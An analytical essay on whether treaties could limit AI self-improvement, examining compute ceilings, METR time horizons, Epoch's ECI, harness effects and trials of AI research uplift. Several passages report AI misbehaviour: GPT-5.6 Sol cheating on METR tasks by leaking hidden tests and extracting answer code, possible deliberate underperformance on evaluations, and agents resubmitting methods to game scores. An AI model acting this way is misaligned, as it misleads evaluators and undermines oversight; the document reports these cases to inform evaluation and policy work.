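Aaron Scher reached much higher estimates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

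The results for single levels were erratic, and one implied that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic argued that newer models look better partly because developers train them for the benchmarks, and partly because reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which isn't counted in training compute. Still, Scher and the critic were fairly close when they forecast how far the compute needed to match one particular model would fall over the next year. Scher's central estimate was a factor of 20, and the critic's was about 13.

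Part of the difference between the published rates comes from what they measure. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the computing power needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Developers can catch up quickly because they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Progress at the frontier, where no larger model exists to learn from, may be slower. Models trained before the agreement would remain above a ceiling like MIRI's. The catch-up rate determines how soon a permitted training run could match them, and the frontier rate determines how soon one could go beyond any model built so far.

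The table shows how much two years of progress at each rate would weaken a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The third column gives the lower ceiling that would then be as strict as 10^24 FLOP was at the start. The last column shows how long the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take to reach that lower ceiling at 50% utilisation.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over two years | Equally strict ceiling after two years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
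|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 3 times | 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 6 times | 36 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6 weeks |
| 16 times | 256 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 6 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10 hours |

At 16 times a year or more, the equally strict ceiling would be below 10^22 FLOP, in the range that MIRI's draft leaves without any oversight. Small clusters that were harmless when the agreement began would then need monitoring too. Hardware is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. This makes a forbidden run cheaper, though it does not loosen a ceiling set in FLOP.

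A ceiling would still remove a large part of current growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the combined growth is thirtyfold, and freezing training compute would reduce it to sixfold.

It might leave even less than that if better algorithms inherently help large training runs more than small ones, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues raise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to just two innovations of this kind. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. In small experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

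But the largest of these experiments used 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about frontier models depend on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's essay also attributes much of the improvement to better training data, which may help small runs as much as large ones. The essay's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Over two years that interval becomes 4 to 2,500 times, which is too wide for a regulator who has to decide in advance how fast to lower a ceiling.

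### What training size leaves out

Even a ceiling that kept pace with algorithms would cover only part of the compute behind self-improvement, since OpenAI, for example, appears to have used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments. MIRI's ceiling applies to each run separately. A developer could therefore use 10^24 FLOP on a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and the rules on training size would not require it to report any of them. The research restrictions might forbid experiments that the ceiling allows, but an inspector would then have to look at what the experiments are for.

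Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour what succeeded. Scher and colleagues count both steps as training, but the attempts are a form of inference, and a developer might run them elsewhere and declare only the compute used for the adjustments. The first loophole AI Futures Project describes works the same way. There is also little experience to draw on in setting a limit, since Epoch AI found too little public data on compute used after pretraining to estimate even a trend.

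The largest gap in a ceiling on training compute concerns AI research agents. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it can take only a few. Once a model can automate AI research, it could make rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, without any training run large enough to reach the ceiling.

MIRI's draft allows people to keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to do research that would advance the creation of superintelligence. An agreement signed now would allow the models of late 2026, and METR has since attributed most of the speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI, although with great uncertainty. The exemption for inference is therefore much harder to defend than when MIRI wrote the draft.

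AI Futures Project's rule handles this better, because a company would have to fit its research agents into the same 5% of its compute as its experiments and training. But that 5% would still produce more research each year as the agents improved. Auditors would also have to classify everything the company's chips did, a much larger job than checking the size of its biggest training runs.

### Lowering the ceiling and restricting research

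Defenders of training ceilings respond to most of these objections that the ceiling need not stay fixed. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore block a permanent reduction, and each would have a reason to do so if a lower ceiling hurt its own developers more than the other's.

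Lowering the ceiling also gets harder each time, because smaller clusters become capable of forbidden training and inspectors have to find and monitor more of them. Scher and colleagues think that even if algorithmic efficiency grew only threefold a year, any verification scheme that was not draconian would work for just a few years before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They therefore consider restrictions on research necessary, though unwelcome. If those restrictions slowed algorithmic progress enough, the ceiling would rarely have to be lowered.

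Restrictions on research have precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, including discoveries by private citizens. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, which would make it hard for a government to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Still, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

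The plan also assumes that people do the research. Interviews and employment records would not reveal an undeclared research programme in which copies of a model did most of the work on a small cluster. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective in that case. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. They could not rely on deleting the model, because no state could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. He concludes that a ceiling has to be in force before developers train models that can automate AI research.

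## Test scores and task lengths

Under a limit on compute, a developer can still get more out of the same chips. A limit on test scores would restrict those gains too, because a test measures the finished model, whatever mix of hardware and ideas went into it. Two measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, can track AI progress over several years. The time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best existing benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. A measure used to set a cap must meet a higher standard than one used to forecast, because rivals would have to get the same number from the same model.

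### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct.
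2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long.
3. The model attempts each task six times, inside software that gives it tools. Reviewers then look for cheating and check that the model had a large enough budget of tokens.
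4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

Suppose a model has even odds (50%) of success on eight-hour tasks, and its odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67%) on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on two-hour tasks, so its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. If a treaty set a limit in hours without specifying a success rate, its parties could disagree about this model's horizon by a factor of four.

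Horizons are measured by how long tasks take people. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for eight hours. The model's chance of success on tasks of that length is about even on average, but it varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

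The human times also depend on who is timed. METR's professionals have no prior experience with the project a task comes from, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner. If a developer under a cap could time its own experienced staff, every task and the model's horizon would look shorter.

### Few long tasks, fewer measured times

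Long tasks matter most for a cap, because short ones no longer distinguish the best models from one another, but METR has the least data on long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which increased the total from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the other 26.

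Timing skilled people on every task would take a lot of labour. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours, so 30 such tasks would take 3,600 hours, about two years of one person's work, not counting failed attempts.

The new suite changed the scores of old models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. GPT-5 would therefore have been under a three-hour cap when measured on the old tasks but over it on the new ones. METR points out that most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance because those intervals are wide. The revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

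In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A model slightly over a time horizon limit in February could have been under it in March without any change to the model itself.

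METR also treats each human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons without this assumption, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since people who failed might have needed longer than those who succeeded. It is hard to know how much weight these failures deserve, because a failure may mean that the task was hard or only that the contractor gave up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that METR has itself played down its data on how reliably people finish long tasks, because participants had little incentive to complete them.

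The largest effect in ErnestScribbler's analysis comes from a systematic error in the human times. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 24 hours could actually be between about 10 and 55 hours.

Doubling times changed much less, by under 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. This seems to favour capping the rate of progress rather than the level. But ErnestScribbler kept METR's tasks, and changing the tasks in January shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131.

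Another problem with a rate cap is that equal multiples of task length are not equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet two years later, so most of that rise was in the range where difficulty barely increases. A rule that treated the pace of those years as normal would set its baseline too high.

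By May 2026 the suite was too easy for the best models. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used a new suite with much longer tasks. It also reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks in the new suite that take a person about a week. Most of the human times in this suite are again estimates. METR can now measure models that were beyond the old suite's range, but the results depend even more on guesses about how long people would take.

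### A 24-hour cap applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

A rule might bar developers from deploying any model with a 50% horizon above 24 hours. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions).

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Whether the model would comply with the imagined cap depends on what METR does with such attempts:

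| Treatment of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Complies |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breaches |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Breaches |

When a model steals the answer, an evaluator might record a failure because the model has not shown that it can do the work, or discard the attempt because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the work itself. Counting the attempt as a success measures whether the model gets results by any means available, which may be useful to know but is a poor guide to research ability.

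Even METR's standard method does not settle the question, because its interval runs up to 40 hours and includes the cap. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models.

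The standard method lowers the measured horizon each time METR catches a model cheating, so a developer near a cap would benefit from a model that cheated often and got caught. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. A treaty would therefore have to specify the instructions and how to score cheating, as well as the number of hours.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

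The ECI uses results from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so it does not depend on any single set of tasks. Ho and colleagues developed the underlying method, which resembles item response theory, a set of statistical techniques for comparing students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

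*C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise as models approach and pass that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, and Epoch AI would infer the same capability from either score.

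Epoch AI estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. It can compare two models that were given different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

The formula fixes only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the 90% interval for every other model describes its position relative to them. This matters for a cap because the frontier is now well above 150. A new model that scores 170, for example, is twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If new data widened the estimated gap between the two reference models by 5%, but didn't change the new model's estimated distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new model's score would drop to about 168.

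At 15 points a year, one point equals 365 / 15 ≈ 24 days of progress, so a two-point revision represents about seven weeks of progress. A company that had planned a release around the limit would care a great deal about that difference.

The rate depends on who calculates it. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under a cap of 15 points a year, only the first rate would be legal. The different periods may explain part of the gap. A treaty would therefore have to specify the period, the edition of the index and the organisation that computes it.

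### Wrong answer keys and exhausted tests

Errors in individual benchmarks also affect the combined score. The first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in more than 40% of its problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes correcting for such errors by rescaling the results so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. But Epoch AI can make this correction only after someone has found the errors, and by then a regulator may already have acted on the old scores.

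Flaws in a test can make scores too low or too high. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, has 500 problems in which models must fix real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores.

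A benchmark also stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. With ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, a model at 170 ECI points should score 99.4% and a model at 175 should score 99.8%. At 15 points a year, that five-point gap is four months of progress, and a few errors in the answer key could hide it.

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Those 14 months are less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

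A combined index can handle saturation if harder tests are added as models reach the top of the old ones. However, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjustment, so a model that did almost perfectly on everything would have no ECI until someone wrote new tests. Rivals would then have to agree on which tests to add with the cap already in force. Each could roughly predict which new tests its own model would do badly on, and would have reason to prefer those.

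### Tests of AI research itself

The benchmarks in the ECI cover a wide range of abilities, and most of them have little to do with building AI. A few other tests come closer to the work that a cap on self-improvement is meant to limit:

| Test | What the AI does | Best result at launch |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (METR, 2024) | Works on seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems | About four times the experts' score when both had two hours; behind the experts after eight hours |
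| MLE-bench (OpenAI, 2024) | Enters 75 past machine learning competitions | At least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them |
| CORE-Bench (Princeton, 2024) | Reproduces published results from the authors' code | 21% at the hardest level |
| PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) | Reproduces 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code | 21% |

The launch scores come from models now far behind the frontier, so they are only a lower bound on what current systems can do. METR has since added RE-Bench to its time-horizon suite. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, who co-created CORE-Bench, declared it solved.

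METR has also developed the expenditure horizon, a measure that cannot saturate in the usual way. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

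Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons, which are the budgets above which a human became a better buy than the AI, ranged from zero to $3,300.

This comes closer to measuring self-improvement than any exam does, because it measures how cheaply AI can improve the training of an AI model, including the cost of experiments. But the figure for human cost is based on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimate of the effort, and METR calls it very uncertain. The contest also gets harder with every new record, so a regulator could not easily compare results from different years.

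A computer can check the results of most of these tests, but not the choice of a research direction, which may be the last part of the work that AI takes over. In its November update, METR therefore asked models to design new evaluations, which its own researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

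Tests like these would be a better measure of how close full automation is than another coding benchmark. Their drawback for a treaty is that the score is the opinion of a few people at one organisation. A company whose next model depended on that opinion would contest it. METR also has only a few such tasks, so it can't yet tell how fast models are improving at them.

Models that score high on tests that computers can check can still do poor work elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own daily work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

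Company data show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real research, while the best models' horizon on METR's suite was about a working week. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over. Still, a cap set in METR's hours could start to restrict AI development long before AI could do real research tasks of that length.

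### The harness as part of the score

A score depends on both the model and its harness. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of these environments. ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

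An 80% cap would have allowed GPT-6 Astra under the first harness and banned it under the second. Neither a re-estimate nor a change of tasks could explain the difference. A treaty that caps a test score must therefore also specify the harness, because otherwise the parties have not agreed on a definite limit.

Choosing which harness to hold fixed is harder. Using the same one for every model makes companies' scores comparable, but it may hide what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The danger depends on the best harness anyone is likely to use, and developers keep improving theirs after the test. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the test creators' harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Kapoor's team then corrected grading errors by hand, which raised the score to 95%. One option is to test every model with both a common harness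 and its developer's best one, and apply the cap to the higher score.

Harness effects are sometimes smaller than this. Before METR moved its time-horizon tests to new software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in the old software to 164 in the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Part of these differences was chance, and when METR repeated the comparison with three models on its newer tasks, the horizons hardly differed. The effect apparently varies with the model and the test, so negotiators could not agree on a standard correction in advance.

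### Private tasks and outside testers

A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score does not prove that it lacks an ability. One proposed remedy is to keep the tasks private, so that a developer cannot train a model on the answers or prepare it to fail particular questions. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests an open model hosted by another company, uses only hosts that store no data from the test. Under a treaty, however, a company that disputes its score could not inspect the private questions.

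The other remedy is to have outsiders run the tests, with enough access to see how a model arrived at its result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI system that reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that might have made the results misleading. METR also had access to the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviews of a model's reasoning work best if the developer has not trained the model to make its reasoning look good, since that would put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. An outside tester has to take the developer's word that it has not done such training, or inspect the training.

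A full time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and METR does not have the staff to cover every important release. Its list of recent models without a measured time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Under a cap, someone would have to pay for enough testers to measure every frontier model, and developers would have to wait for the results.

The testers would also need more independence than METR has had so far. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

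## Controlled experiments on how much AI speeds up research

Uplift is how much faster researchers work because they have AI. Test scores show what a model can do but don't measure uplift. The most direct way to measure it is to compare similar work done with and without AI, but company records usually cover only the work done with AI. So when Epoch AI studied the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it had to ask AI models to estimate how long the engineers would have needed without AI. Such estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

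A fair comparison has to hold the tasks, the people's skill and the required quality constant. Randomly assigning who uses AI, and on which tasks, does this on average. The experimenters must also decide in advance what they will count. Output can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI can write longer code that does the same job and developers can split the same work into more pieces.

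### METR's trial of 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial of this kind for METR. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial had three steps:

1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
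2. A simulated coin flip decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developers did the work, usually recording their screens, and reported how long it took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. When they used AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected a speedup. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

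The difference in raw averages was 34%, larger than the 19% estimate, because the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this. They also looked for possible reasons for the slowdown, and found that developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and lost more time on the tasks they knew best.

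The 19% figure is no longer a useful estimate, because the models are long out of date and the developers knew their code unusually well. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their actual results is still relevant, because it casts doubt on self-reported estimates such as the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026. In a May survey by METR (2026), its own employees gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they had this trial in mind.

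### A control group that did not want to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

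Both results are consistent with AI having no effect. METR thinks both probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept that condition.

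An invented example shows how strong this bias can be. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five of them take nine hours each and the other five take two hours each, so AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five nine-hour tasks, the trial finds a saving of 10%.

The actual bias was probably smaller, since METR believes only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. But the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI, who matter most for a limit on automated research. Time was also harder to record than in 2025, because developers who used agents often worked on something else while the agents ran. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

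### From one fast task to a research cycle

A company can avoid the recruiting problem by testing the model without a human partner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a task that the company gives every new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

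The figure of 52 measures the speed of a program, not the speed of research. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not carry over to real training. The human figure is the time a person needs for a fourfold gain. It doesn't show what the same person would achieve with more time or with Claude's help, so it doesn't make the task a measure of uplift.

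Even if AI did one step of research 52 times faster, the other steps would take as long as before. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect on the whole:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the step took, and *s* is how many times faster the step has become. Suppose a research cycle takes 50 working days, and optimising code takes 20% of that, or ten days.

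| Speed-up of the optimising step | Days for that step | Days for the whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 times | 3.3 | 43.3 | 1.15 |
| 52 times | 0.2 | 40.2 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 40 | 1.25 |

Raising the speed-up from 3 times to 52 times saves only about three more days. The share of the cycle that AI speeds up matters much more. If AI did 60% of the cycle 52 times faster, the whole cycle would run about 2.4 times faster. AI can double the pace of the cycle only if it speeds up work that used to take at least half the time.

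The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions, but they may not. Anthropic reports that its staff now use Claude for projects that nobody would otherwise have started, and the formula does not count the value of those projects. It also reports that Claude writes code faster than people can review it, so code now waits longer for review. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a similar pattern in an analysis of data on more than 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. With agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741% but software releases by only 20%.

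### Research questions without an answer key

Research also involves choosing a direction and judging whether a result is good. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, so it could not look up the answer, and had the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

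The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that analyzes tables no longer resemble what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each paper's research question, $3,000 of credit to run itself and its helpers, and rented chips for experiments.

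The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible ideas, close to the ones the authors had first tried. But they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small experiments that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw much the same failures, although this agent used up its credit in just over two days.

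Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. That doubt does not explain the whole result, since nearly all the collaborators they surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, and the agents did not. Newer models may do better. The experiment did not include a group of people working with agents, so its results apply more to full automation than to uplift.

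How much the rejections matter for a cap depends on what proportion of frontier AI development is open-ended research. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, made as developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the proportion.

Anthropic tested the research judgement of Claude models by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. However, at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

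### Agents against alignment researchers

Agents do far better when a program can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on fixing ten known faults in the behaviour of small open models, including deception and flattery. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score on several safety benchmarks. A method did not count if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

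For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, after up to eight hours' work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the humans. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The agents could see a score and revise their ideas, which the researchers could not do, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top one would score more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. An earlier Anthropic experiment was similarly uneven. Its agents far outperformed two human researchers on another safety problem, but the agents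 worked for a total of 800 hours and the researchers had about a week.

The improvements seem real, since they held up on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

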